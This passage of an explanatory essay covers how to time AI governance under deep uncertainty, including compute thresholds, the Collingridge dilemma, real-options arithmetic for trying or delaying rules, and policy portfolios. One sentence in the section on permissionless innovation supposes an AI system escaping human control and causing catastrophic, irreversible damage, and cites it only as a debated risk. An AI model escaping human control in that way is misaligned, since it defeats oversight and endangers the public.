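# Portfolio approaches to early AI governance under deep uncertainty

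## The choice between acting early and waiting to learn

AI governance is the laws, standards, treaties and informal norms through which governments, companies and others try to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Policymakers can write rules now, knowing little about these systems, or wait until they know more and risk acting too late. One response is a portfolio approach, whose supporters would start several different measures early and at small scale, expect most of them to prove useless, and drop the useless ones as evidence comes in.

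The training-compute threshold is an example of a measure whose value nobody could have known at the start. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the results of tests for dangerous abilities to the federal government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Both thresholds applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better conditions, which the Secretary then had to update regularly (Federal Register, 2023).

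The number rested on a guess that more compute makes a more capable model, and that a more capable model is more dangerous. Other rule-makers made the same guess but set different thresholds. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a developer who crosses it must assess and mitigate "systemic risk" and report serious incidents, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. Proposed international agreements also differ. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a level above which training would be illegal, and those levels range from 10^24 to 10^27.

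Two developments then made the guess less reliable. First, the compute behind leading models has doubled roughly every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that pace, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about twenty months, while a fixed threshold stays the same. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Second, OpenAI introduced a "reasoning" model in late 2024, which spends extra compute while answering (inference) rather than in training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a counterpart given a small amount of additional training for reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of hard science questions, and o1 scored 77%. None of the three threshold regimes that Ansari (2026)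 surveyed in *Beyond Training* attaches any duty to inference.

The threshold still has some value, though. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that a model trained with about 10^24 operations could match the science score of one trained with ten times as much, but it needed about 1.6 million tokens (fragments of text) to do so, compared with about 111,000 for the larger model. Gains from generating more tokens also flattened out in every period studied, so training compute still limits what a model can do. The paper is less reassuring about the possibility that developers use cheap inference to produce high-quality training data for the next model. The conditions for that are in place, and outsiders cannot see whether developers are doing it.

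Nearly three years after the order, the evidence on its central threshold was mixed. President Donald Trump had already revoked the order in January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order's 2026 successor, Executive Order 14409, instead calls for classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The EU's threshold remains in force. The American threshold could be seen as a wasted effort or as a modest first try at a problem that nobody knew how to measure. Which description is fairer depends on the alternatives available in 2023, and on how the harm from being wrong early compares with the harm from being wrong late.

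### Uncertainty without agreed odds

A car insurer can predict fairly well how many drivers will crash, but not which ones. The economist Frank Knight called this kind of ignorance "risk" in 1921 and reserved the word "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can calculate the odds. Under risk, the standard procedure is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total.

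Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of outcomes or the right model of how actions lead to them. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND and an early statement of the idea, adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes. The compute threshold involves all three problems. Experts disagree about whether training compute is what makes a model dangerous, how likely a catastrophe is in any given decade, and how to weigh a small chance of disaster against a delay in medical or economic benefits.

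A hypothetical example shows the problem with the standard procedure. Suppose a reporting rule costs one unit and, if a certain danger is real, prevents a loss of 500 units. The rule is worth adopting if the probability of the danger exceeds 1 in 500, or 0.2%. If one competent expert puts the probability at 2% and another at 0.02%, the expected benefit is ten units on the first estimate and a tenth of a unit on the second. Both calculations are correct, but the rule is worth adopting only on the first. Some decision theorists would reply that a policymaker can still settle on a personal probability, perhaps by averaging the two. Averaging gives an expected benefit of about five units, which favors adoption, but this result depends on how much weight the policymaker gives each expert, which is what is in dispute.

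Lempert and colleagues proposed looking instead for robust strategies, which do tolerably well in many plausible futures even if they are the best choice in none. They observed that such strategies are often adaptive, changing as information arrives. In AI governance, a strategy would have to be robust to many uncertainties. LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field, sorts the unsettled questions into those about the technology, those about who will build and deploy it, and those about which interventions are workable. It then lists proposals ranging from company safety practices to licensing and a permanent halt. Different answers to the unsettled questions favour different proposals.

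### Why the timing is awkward

Waiting for better information is riskier if governments can't act quickly once they have it, and legal scholars doubt that they can. Technology keeps changing while legislators respond, so law tends to lag behind it, which these scholars call the "pacing problem". *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer, 2022) argued that the US Congress has failed to keep up and has passed most of the work to agencies that are themselves overwhelmed. AI probably makes the lag worse. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that a model may have abilities its own makers are unaware of, and that a government needs years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers.

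A related difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and once the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. A young technology is easy to steer because few people depend on it, but for the same reason its effects have not yet appeared. By the time it has spread enough for them to appear, firms have invested in it and users have arranged their lives around it, so both will resist interference. Collingridge called this growing resistance to change "entrenchment".

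Thierer's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) treats the dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but they call for different solutions. A legislature that could pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know which law to pass in a technology's early years.

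*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, argues that the dilemma is less disabling in practice than its bluntest version implies. Rich countries cleaned up their cars even though millions of polluting ones were already on the road. Civil aviation became very safe, although nobody could calculate all the ways an aircraft might fail, because a small number of competent organisations built redundancy into everything. The article explains that knowledge and control vary separately, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. But it counts late regulation as a success only if the damage beforehand is not sudden or irreversible. It also places AI among the hard cases, alongside synthetic biology and climate engineering, because these technologies are so loosely defined that lawmakers easily aim at the wrong thing and small technical advances fall outside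 the rules. The trouble that reasoning models have caused for compute thresholds is a good example.

Writers who cite the dilemma often leave out Collingridge's recommendations for dealing with it, which Genus and Stirling (2018) recover in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Since mistakes are unavoidable, he wanted decisions that people could correct. Such decisions keep other options open, make errors quick to detect, and have a low "control cost", his term for the expense of correcting a mistaken decision. When nobody knows the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that less is lost if they fail. He had technologies such as nuclear power in mind, but the same criteria apply to rules.

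### The ladder of commitment

Measures to govern AI differ greatly in how much they commit anyone to, from a published proposal to a treaty. The level of commitment to a single idea can also change over time. Ruiloba Portilla describes a proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, for an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and put those above 10^22 under supervision. It is only a proposal at present, but if states ratified it, it would be among the most demanding technology treaties ever made.

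| Rung | AI example | Cost of starting | What withdrawal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published proposal | MIRI's draft agreement | The authors' time | The authors drop it |
| Voluntary norm | Developers let the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Either side walks away |
| Pilot | A trial scheme with a few firms | A supervising team and the firms' effort | The end date passes |
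| Regulation | The reporting duty under Executive Order 14110 | Compliance by every covered firm, and enforcement | A new order or rule |
| Statute | The EU AI Act | Long legislative bargaining, then compliance | A new vote of the legislature |
| Treaty | MIRI's agreement, if ratified | Bargaining between states, and verification | Formal exit, with damage to trust |

Measures higher on the ladder burden more people and need more agreement to end, but they can reach developers who would rather not cooperate, which a voluntary norm cannot do. Thierer sees the looseness of the lower rungs as a strength and describes "soft law" (voluntary codes and standards) as informal, iterative and experimental. The US government deliberately chose a low rung in 2026. Its new order encourages developers to give officials access to frontier models 30 days before release and explicitly rules out licensing,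 as reported in Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The order of the rungs is only a rough guide to how hard a measure is to remove. Executive Order 14110 bound companies but took only a signature to revoke, while an industry may find it very hard to abandon a voluntary standard once everyone has built products around it. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to change than people expect. Even a stopgap can persist, as the 10^26 figure from the 2023 order did when it reappeared in the AI Diffusion Framework, a 2025 US export-control rule, where Kumar and Manning note that it was used to identify "controlled models".

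Withdrawing a rule is also different from undoing its effects. A legislature may need two years to repeal a reporting duty, but once it does, firms stop filing reports and few effects remain. It can repeal a licensing rule overnight, but the small firms that closed under the rule do not reopen. Permissive rules can also have lasting effects. If a government allows developers to publish the weights of a dangerous model and later changes its mind, it can ban further releases but cannot recall the copies. A measure therefore counts as reversible here only if governments can withdraw it later at small cost and its effects then largely fade. The same test should apply to inaction, since some of what happens while a government waits is also permanent.

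### Seeding, pruning and the four positions

Seeding means introducing a measure early, at small scale or low cost, so that others can test it or adopt it later. Pruning means ending or shrinking a measure because evidence shows that its benefits do not justify its burdens. In a portfolio approach, policymakers do both and judge measures as a set. Five rules that all rely on training compute make a poor portfolio, even if each looks sensible alone, because a single technical change could make them all ineffective. A compute threshold, an incident-reporting scheme and a testing institute are less likely to fail for the same reason.

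Several existing tools serve these purposes. A real option, an idea from finance, is the right but not the obligation to take a major step later, when more is known, and a small early measure can create one. Adaptive management means running a policy as a planned experiment, with monitoring and set times for changing it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this approach as the default for new technologies. In a regulatory sandbox, firms test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. A sunset clause ends a law or agency on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts, tightens, loosens or ends a measure when it is met. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest proposes AI statutes built from triggers, with different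 rules taking effect depending on what AI turns out to do.

People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do first. Supporters of trying many measures would adopt a varied set of cheap, reversible ones now and cut some later, which works only if someone actually cuts them. Those who would wait, including Thierer, would enforce existing law, rely on voluntary standards and write new rules only after actual harms show what the rules should say. Winter and Bullock would build capacity first, spending almost without limit on expertise, information and legal authority while avoiding heavy regulation until the need for it is clear. Advocates of firm early limits, such as the MIRI team, would prohibit the most dangerous development without waiting for proof of the danger, because they think a large enough mistake would leave no chance to learn from it.

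## The case for trying many reversible policies

Listokin's *Learning Through Policy Variation* (2008) offers a general argument that could justify adopting early AI measures even when most are expected to fail. If a government can drop a policy that turns out badly, the damage lasts only as long as the trial, while a policy that turns out well can stay in force indefinitely. Uncertainty about the result, which cautious policymakers usually count against a new policy, is then a reason to try it. The wider the range of possible results, the more a government gains from keeping the good policies and dropping the rest.

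### A trial that will probably fail

Listokin's example has two policies. Policy A is already in force and is certain to yield $50 a year in benefits. Policy B costs $20 to introduce and has a 0.2 probability of yielding $120 a year; otherwise it yields nothing. Running B for one year shows which outcome is true. B's expected benefit is $24 a year, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours A.

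The comparison changes once it covers later years. At a discount rate of 10%, a benefit of $50 a year for ever is worth 50/0.1, or $500 today, and that is the value of keeping A. A government that tries B first pays $20. One time in five, B works, and keeping it for ever is worth $1,200. Four times in five, the government loses a year's benefits and goes back to A, which is then worth 500/1.1, or $454.55, in today's money. The value of trying B first is therefore:

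−20 + (0.2 × 1,200) + (0.8 × 454.55) = 583.64

Listokin gives $585.82 because his formula does not discount B's first-year benefit, and some of his other figures are a few dollars off for the same reason. This does not change the conclusion. Trying B first is worth about $84 more than keeping A, even though B will probably fail.

Most of this value comes from the option to abandon B after a year. A government that had to keep B permanently would gain only $220 from it, so that option is worth the other $364. With it, the trial is worthwhile even if B has only a 9% chance of success.

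However, trying B first is worthwhile only if the government learns quickly whether B works. During the trial, it gives up $50 a year for a policy that yields $24 on average. Trying B first is worth about $551 if the trial takes two years, $521 if it takes three, and $493 if it takes four, which is less than A is worth. The break-even point is about 3.7 years. Some AI measures could easily take longer than that to judge. For example, a government can learn little from a duty to report serious incidents until enough incidents have occurred to show a pattern.

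The result also depends on the introduction cost and the discount rate. An introduction cost above about $104 would cancel B's advantage. A lower discount rate would increase it, because the gains from success come mainly in later years. At 5%, A is worth $1,000 and trying B first is worth about $1,222.

Several governments can also learn from one trial. Suppose B's chance of success is only 8%. Trying it is then worth about $494 to a single state, which should instead keep A and get $500. But if a second state of the same size watches the trial and copies B only if it works, the trial is worth about $551 to the second state. The average for the two states is about $523, more than the $500 each would get by keeping A. Listokin concludes that a federal system should try policies that no single government would find worthwhile, and that national legislatures should be slower to override state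 laws.

### Which option to try first

Listokin took his theory from the economist Martin Weitzman. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) imagines a searcher called Pandora, who faces several closed boxes. Each box holds an unknown reward, and opening it costs money and may take time. Pandora keeps only the best reward she has found, and she has to decide which box to open first and when to stop.

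Weitzman's solution gives each box a number, its reservation price. This is the certain reward that would leave Pandora indifferent between taking it and opening the box with that reward as a fallback. If the box costs c to open and holds a reward x, the reservation price z solves

z = −c + β × E[max(x, z)]

where β is the discount factor for the time the box takes to open and E means the average over possible rewards. Pandora should always open the box with the highest reservation price next. She should stop once the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

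The rule can put an apparently inferior option first. In Weitzman's example, a company can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to research, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. At 10% interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet omega has the higher reservation price, 58.0 against 55.8, so the company should research omega first. It can then research alpha if omega fails, and avoid paying for alpha if omega succeeds. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains that in a similar case, opening the riskier box first gives the searcher more information about what to do next.

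Weitzman's gain from the better order is small, 56.3 against 55.9. The more useful result is that outcomes below the reservation price don't affect the ranking, because Pandora would discard a reward of 30 just as readily as a reward of zero. Long shots with large payoffs should therefore often come early. If all the options lead to the same prize, though, Pandora should start with the one that has the highest chance of success per dollar. A long shot deserves an early trial only if its success would be worth more than the success of the safer options.

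In a footnote, Weitzman suggests accounting for accidents by reducing β to reflect the chance that opening a box causes a catastrophe that ends the search and wipes out the rewards. In his example, a 1% chance of an accident during the research on omega lowers its reservation price just enough to put alpha first. The two reservation prices were already close, but the calculation shows how much the case for trying long shots early depends on being able to survive their failures.

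Later economists changed other assumptions. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, showed that for a large class of learning rules, reservation prices still give the best order even when the searcher learns about the options along the way. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, let the searcher take a box without opening it, as a legislature does when it enacts an untested law. This may change both the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop.

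### From one trial to a set

Weitzman's model covers only a searcher who opens one box at a time, but a government facing a fast-moving technology may need to run its trials at the same time. If it tries ten proposals, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 65%.

Real proposals are rarely this independent. Suppose that half the time some shared cause makes all ten fail, and that otherwise each has a 20% chance of success. Each proposal still has a 10% chance overall, so an official who assessed them one at a time would see no difference. But the chance of at least one success falls to 45%. The table shows how that chance changes when the government adds more proposals of the same kind, or divides ten among groups that each have their own cause of failure.

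| Set of proposals, each with a 10% chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Ten, all independent | 65% |
| Ten, with one shared cause of failure | 45% |
| Twenty, with one shared cause of failure | 49% |
| Ten, in two groups of five with separate causes | 56% |
| Ten, in five groups of two with separate causes | 63% |

Doubling the number of proposals adds only four percentage points, and no number of them could push the figure above 50%, because half the time they all fail together. Splitting the original ten into two groups helps more than adding ten, so variety matters more than number. In AI governance, measures that don't all rely on training compute could still fail together if they all depend on the goodwill of the same few developers. Similarly, one federal statute could override all the American states' AI laws, however varied they look.

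Turk (2022), in *A Portfolio Approach to Policymaking Uncertainty*, draws a similar lesson from the mathematics that investors use to choose shares. His example is litter in a state park. The state could fine litterers or install bins, and each policy has an expected net benefit of about $8 million, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of $6 million. If the state does both at half strength, and the uncertainties are unrelated, the expected benefit stays at $8 million and the standard deviation falls to about $4 million. Adding an advertising campaign lowers the standard deviation slightly further, even though the campaign is riskier than either of the other policies.

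Unlike shares, rules are costly to add and may interfere with one another. Some also achieve little if only partly carried out; Turk's example is a half-built bridge. An agreement to limit large training runs could likewise achieve little if half the countries able to conduct them stayed out. He advises favouring rules with high expected benefits that work well together and are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

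Turk would also leave out any rule whose expected costs exceed its benefits, whereas Listokin would sometimes try a policy that looks worse than the existing one. They differ because Turk's rules all stay in force, so a bad one keeps imposing costs, while Listokin's government drops bad policies and bears their costs only briefly. A government that rarely repeals its policies should therefore use Turk's stricter standard. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* suggests that many governments are in this position, since it finds that they rarely repeal regulations.

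Similar policies do have one advantage. Listokin and Weitzman both point out that if two policies tend to succeed or fail together, trying one provides information about the other. A government with time to run trials in sequence can test one of them before paying for the rest. If it has to start them all at once, the similarity only increases the chance that they all fail.

### Telling successes from failures

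Regulators may have trouble justifying such trials. US agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of major rules, but Listokin noted that the official 2003 guidance did not ask them to value what they might learn from a rule. An analyst following that guidance would compare the $220 from keeping B forever with the $500 from A, and would reject B without counting the $364 option to abandon it.

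Courts made it harder for financial regulators to try reversible policies. According to *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a ten-year line of appeal cases set a very high bar for the regulators' economic analysis. In the last of them, *Business Roundtable*, the court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that gave shareholders access to the company's ballot for electing directors. Listokin had suggested a few years earlier that this kind of reform might be worth trying even if its critics were right that it would probably do harm.

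In *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, Spitzer and Talley (2014) model a regulator whose decisions a court reviews. The regulator can study a rule in advance, or adopt it provisionally and return to the old rule if it fails. They found no principled reason to leave the value of provisional adoption out of a cost-benefit analysis. They also found that regulators are plausibly too eager to experiment and judges too resistant, so a court that deferred to the regulator would probably allow too many experiments.

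The government also has to evaluate each trial correctly, which becomes harder as the number of trials grows. Suppose again that ten proposals each have a 10% chance of success, so that on average one is good and nine are bad. If the evaluation wrongly approves one bad policy in ten, it will approve about 0.9 bad policies for each good one. Nearly half of the policies the government keeps will then be bad.

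*Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) proposed reducing such errors by randomly assigning people, firms or places to different legal rules. When states choose their own laws, a state that adopts a rule may differ from its neighbours in many other ways, so nobody can be sure that the rule caused the difference in results. The paper compares this to a drug study in which patients choose between the medicine and the placebo. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them alike on average in everything except the rule, including features that nobody thought to measure.

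Governments have run randomized trials of social programmes since 1968. A US statute, for instance, required such trials of ways to improve care for chronically ill Medicare patients, and one of them tested phone calls from nurses. But governments have almost never randomized the legal duties of ordinary citizens and companies. Abramowicz and colleagues propose that agencies eventually presume in favour of a trial and publish a "randomization impact statement" to justify their decisions. They also propose "self-executing" experiments, in which a statute sets up the trial and the result automatically changes the law. Two parties that disagree about a rule's effects might both agree to such a trial before the result is known, since each expects it to support their view.

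Testing an AI rule on some firms but not others would work best when the rule covers many similar firms. A regulator could require half of several thousand employers to audit their hiring software and compare the outcomes. It would learn little from dividing six leading AI developers into two groups of three, because differences between the companies would obscure the effect of the rule. The groups would also affect each other, since people everywhere use the same models.

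### The Burkean objection

The eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke distrusted reforms based on abstract reasoning. He thought that old institutions embody more experience than any reformer has, and he wanted change to come in small steps, with the effects of each observed before the next. A Burkean would call the figures the weakest part of Listokin's example, because Policy A may protect something that nobody has listed among its benefits, and because reformers tend to underestimate what can go wrong.

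Listokin replies that his approach is also empirical, because it tests a policy instead of trusting a prediction and restores the old policy if the new one fails. He adds that a Burkean who wants to watch each step before taking the next must also believe that governments can learn and change course. Small steps can be slow, and some policies cannot be divided into steps.

This reply works if reformers are sometimes too hopeful and sometimes too pessimistic, because the true range of results is then wider than they think and a trial is worth more. It fails if they are consistently too hopeful, as Burke suspected. Someone who puts B's chance of success at 20% when the true chance is 8% will recommend a trial that loses money. People are likely to be optimistic about policies they propose, so an estimate from someone with no stake in the proposal would be safer.

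Listokin's example also shows that a Burkean should fear lasting harm most, since a large temporary failure may be tolerable when a small permanent one is not. Suppose that a failed trial of B does harm instead of yielding nothing. If the harm lasts only for the trial year, the trial remains worthwhile until the harm reaches about $115, more than twice A's annual benefit. If the harm continues forever after the government drops B, the trial stops being worthwhile at about $10.50 a year. Listokin accepts that it may be better to wait and learn more before trying a policy whose effects are irreversible.

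Listokin also ranks institutions by how easily they can reverse themselves. In the United States, constitutional amendments are the hardest to undo, followed by statutes. Agency rules are easier to change, and so are court decisions where judges feel free to depart from precedent. Experiments therefore fit agencies better than legislatures, unless a statute includes a way to end the policy. Listokin suggests a statute that schedules several policies in turn, each with a sunset clause, so that the government would move to the next policy unless legislators acted to keep the current one.

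### Why politicians avoid experiments

Policy B fails four times in five. A politician who introduces it will probably have to explain a failure at the next election, while most of the benefits of a success would arrive after that politician has left office. Listokin recognises that the desire for re-election therefore often discourages useful trials. Ambition can encourage risk-taking instead, because a politician seeking higher office needs a striking success and loses little more from a large failure than from a small one. Neither motive reliably leads to the experiments that would benefit the public. Politicians could also pass off a favour to a special interest as a bold experiment.

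A portfolio helps with the fear of failure. A minister who runs one trial like B has a 20% chance of success. With five unrelated trials of this kind, the chance of at least one success rises to 67%. Listokin therefore recommends that each regulator control several policies, and suggests that longer terms of office would also help. He thinks regulators hoping for reappointment are too timid, while Spitzer and Talley think regulators are too eager. Both conclusions come from reasoning about incentives, not from counting experiments, and they may apply to different agencies.

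Governments also have a reason to let others go first. In Listokin's original example, where B has a 20% chance, a state that tries B gets about $584, and a state that watches gets about $627. Listokin thinks it is impossible to predict what two such states will do. If each knew the other's choice, one would try B and the other would watch, because even the state that tries B does better than if neither did. But nothing determines which state goes first, so each may wait for the other. Listokin proposes that national governments pay states to experiment. No world government exists to pay countries to test AI policies, but a group of countries could share the cost.

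### Keeping proposals ready

Research on when governments act offers a separate reason to publish proposals that no government is yet willing to adopt. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent "streams": problems that demand attention, policy ideas that specialists develop, and political conditions such as elections and public mood. A major change becomes likely when the three come together. Kingdon called this opportunity a "policy window" and observed that it usually closes quickly. Specialists seldom have time to develop a solution after it opens, so those who succeed have often prepared a proposal earlier and waited for a suitable problem.

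The economist Milton Friedman wrote in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis, real or perceived, brings real change, and that during one "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought the job of people like himself was to develop alternatives and keep them available until they became politically possible.

This would justify drafting AI governance measures that have no chance of adoption today. If a serious AI accident made governments willing to restrict large training runs, a draft treaty such as MIRI's could save months of work. A varied set of drafts would be more useful than many versions of one, because nobody knows what kind of accident will prompt governments to act or what remedy it will require.

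However, legislators in a hurry may adopt the most familiar proposal instead of the best one, and even an easily drafted proposal can be hard to repeal once it becomes law. A short window may also allow only one choice, which undermines the case for long shots. Weitzman shows that if the company in his example could research only one technology, it should choose alpha, the safer one. Supporters of a riskier measure would therefore need to test it on a small scale before the crisis, while there is still time to discard it.

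## The case for waiting before regulating

Listokin's trials carry little risk because the government can drop a policy that fails. Advocates of waiting doubt that this holds for rules on a new technology, because companies can't recover what they spent on compliance when a rule is repealed. If better information is coming, a government may do better to wait and keep the option of regulating later.

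*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) makes the case for waiting in relation to American AI bills. Rinehart, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that regulators hold a real option, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. The full value of a new rule therefore includes its effect on later flexibility as well as its immediate net benefit. Rinehart thinks the pacing problem, which most people see as a reason to hurry, is often a reason to wait, because nobody yet knows where the problems will arise.

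Rinehart applied the argument to two state bills in a longer version, *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, published in The Dispatch. The Texas bill would have required AI distributors to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and created a council with power to issue binding rules on "ethical" AI. Virginia's bill regulated "high-risk" systems in similar terms. Rinehart objected that both states already had laws against discrimination and consumer fraud. He advised legislators to address actual harms, use existing law first, and not hand the difficult decisions to a new agency.

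Rinehart also cited the 636 bills of 2024 and another 444 pending before the end of January 2025. Such counts overstate the rush to regulate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) describes the vast majority of the more than 1,000 state bills of 2025 as harmless, and many of these only set up study committees. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 219 that governors had signed into law by September.

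### How much precaution the position allows

Thierer (2016) gives the position its best-known name in *Permissionless Innovation*. He defines the term to mean that people may try new technologies by default and society deals with problems if they develop. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance has to show why experiments with it must stop. Thierer expects people to adapt to most new technologies through habit, education, social pressure and the courts, and he thinks they learn to adapt mainly by living with the technology.

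Thierer does not rule out precaution. He accepts government restrictions on uranium and bazookas, and he thinks precaution may make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. These criteria are hard to apply to AI because the most serious feared harms meet only some of them. An AI system that escaped human control could do catastrophic and irreversible damage, but experts disagree about how probable this is and when it could happen. Thierer's list does not settle whether precaution is justified when a harm would be very large but is improbable. He would leave that to a cost-benefit analysis, which requires the probabilities that experts dispute.

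Dickinson (2026) goes further in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that a good legal system rarely needs new law for new technology. Contract, tort (the law of compensation for wrongs) and criminal law apply to everyone and have stayed in use through many inventions. Legislators who write special rules early have to guess where the technology is going. They also give the largest companies, which have the most to gain and the best lobbyists, a chance to shape the rules. And because American agencies must follow long procedures to change a rule, one based on a bad guess can stay in force for years.

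Dickinson's argument differs from Rinehart's. The option to regulate later is valuable because legislators may one day use it, but Dickinson hopes they almost never will. Someone persuaded only by Dickinson would see little reason to watch for the right time to regulate.

### The price of a lost option

Rinehart relies on a theory introduced in two 1974 papers, one by the economist Claude Henry and the other, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher. In the standard example, an authority that preserves a tract of wild land this year can still allow building next year, but if it allows building now, it cannot get the wild land back. If it expects to learn more about the land's value, it loses something by deciding now. Arrow and Fisher called this loss "quasi-option value", which OECD guidance defines as the value of the information gained by delaying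 an irreversible commitment.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains why ordinary analysis misses the value of waiting to learn more before building. Analysts tend to replace uncertain future benefits with their average and then compare the totals. This treats the future decision as if someone had to make it today, which makes building immediately look better than it is. Building at once can still be right if the early benefits are large enough.

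Economists who study business investment reached the same result separately. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a company that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a 10% discount rate, building now is worth $300 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The usual advice to invest whenever expected returns exceed the cost is wrong here, because the company would give up an option worth $386 to gain $300. It should build now only if the factory costs less than about $642.

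Pindyck and Avinash Dixit developed this theory in their 1994 book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that their option value is formally the same as the environmental economists' version. In both versions, waiting has value only if the decision-maker will learn something from it and still be free to use what they learn.

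### A rule that might be unnecessary

The same arithmetic applies to a rule. Suppose introducing a rule costs 100, which can't be recovered. The rule is worth 300 if a suspected risk is real and nothing if it isn't. Both possibilities are equally likely, the government will learn which is true in a year, and the discount rate is 10%. Adopting the rule now is worth 0.5 × 300 − 100, or 50. If the government waits, there is a 50% chance that it will adopt the rule for a net gain of 200, and a 50% chance that it will spend nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 200/1.1, or 90.9. It is the better choice, even though adopting the rule now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

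The option to wait also means the government should be more certain that the risk is real before it adopts the rule. Under the ordinary test, the rule is worth adopting if the probability that the risk is real exceeds one in three. If the government can wait a year to find out, it should adopt the rule immediately only if that probability exceeds about 85%.

Other assumptions give other results:

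| Situation | Adopt now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| None of the cost is recoverable | 50 | 90.9 |
| Repeal after a year recovers 80 of the cost | 86.4 | 90.9 |
| None is recoverable, and the delay does harm of 100 if the risk is real | 50 | 40.9 |
| None is recoverable, and the government learns nothing by waiting | 50 | 45.5 |

If a government can recover 80 of the cost, waiting loses most of its advantage, and at 90 the two choices are equal. Harm during the delay can also make acting now the better choice. If none of the cost is recoverable, that happens when a year's delay would do more than about 82 in harm if the risk is real. If 80 is recoverable, harm of about 9 is enough. A government that agrees with every step of Rinehart's reasoning should therefore still adopt some rules early, those that are cheap to undo and address a harm that may already be occurring.

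In the last row, the government has learned nothing after a year and has only postponed the benefit. But the chance of learning does not have to be high for waiting to be the better choice. If the delay does no harm, a 10% chance that the year will settle the question is enough. If the delay would do harm of 20 when the risk is real, the chance has to be at least 32%.

The legal scholars Francesco Parisi, Vincy Fon and Nita Ghei applied this theory to legislation in a 2004 model that treats a new law as an investment. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, list the four conditions under which that model favours delay: the cost of making the law is sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the law's value is growing over time, and its short-term benefits are small. Parisi and colleagues extended the model to include what lawmakers learn by enacting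 a law immediately.

The second condition is the most doubtful for AI. In the worked example, the uncertainty ends on a date known in advance. AI research answers some questions each year, but new models raise others, so a government that waits for the uncertainty to end could wait indefinitely. It would do better to set a trigger in advance for ending the wait.

Fagan and Khan add a crisis that may arrive, at an unknown date, before the law does. Citizens in their model can take precautions that make the law more effective, but the later they expect the law, the fewer precautions they take. For example, people may stay and strengthen their houses if they expect a sea wall soon, but they have no reason to if they expect it too late. Lawmakers should therefore act earlier than they would if citizens did not respond to the timing, although a wall built too early may be in the wrong place. The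 model assumes that citizens and lawmakers have the same aims, so it would apply to AI developers only as far as they share the government's aims, which competition among developers may prevent.

### Whether harms appear only in use

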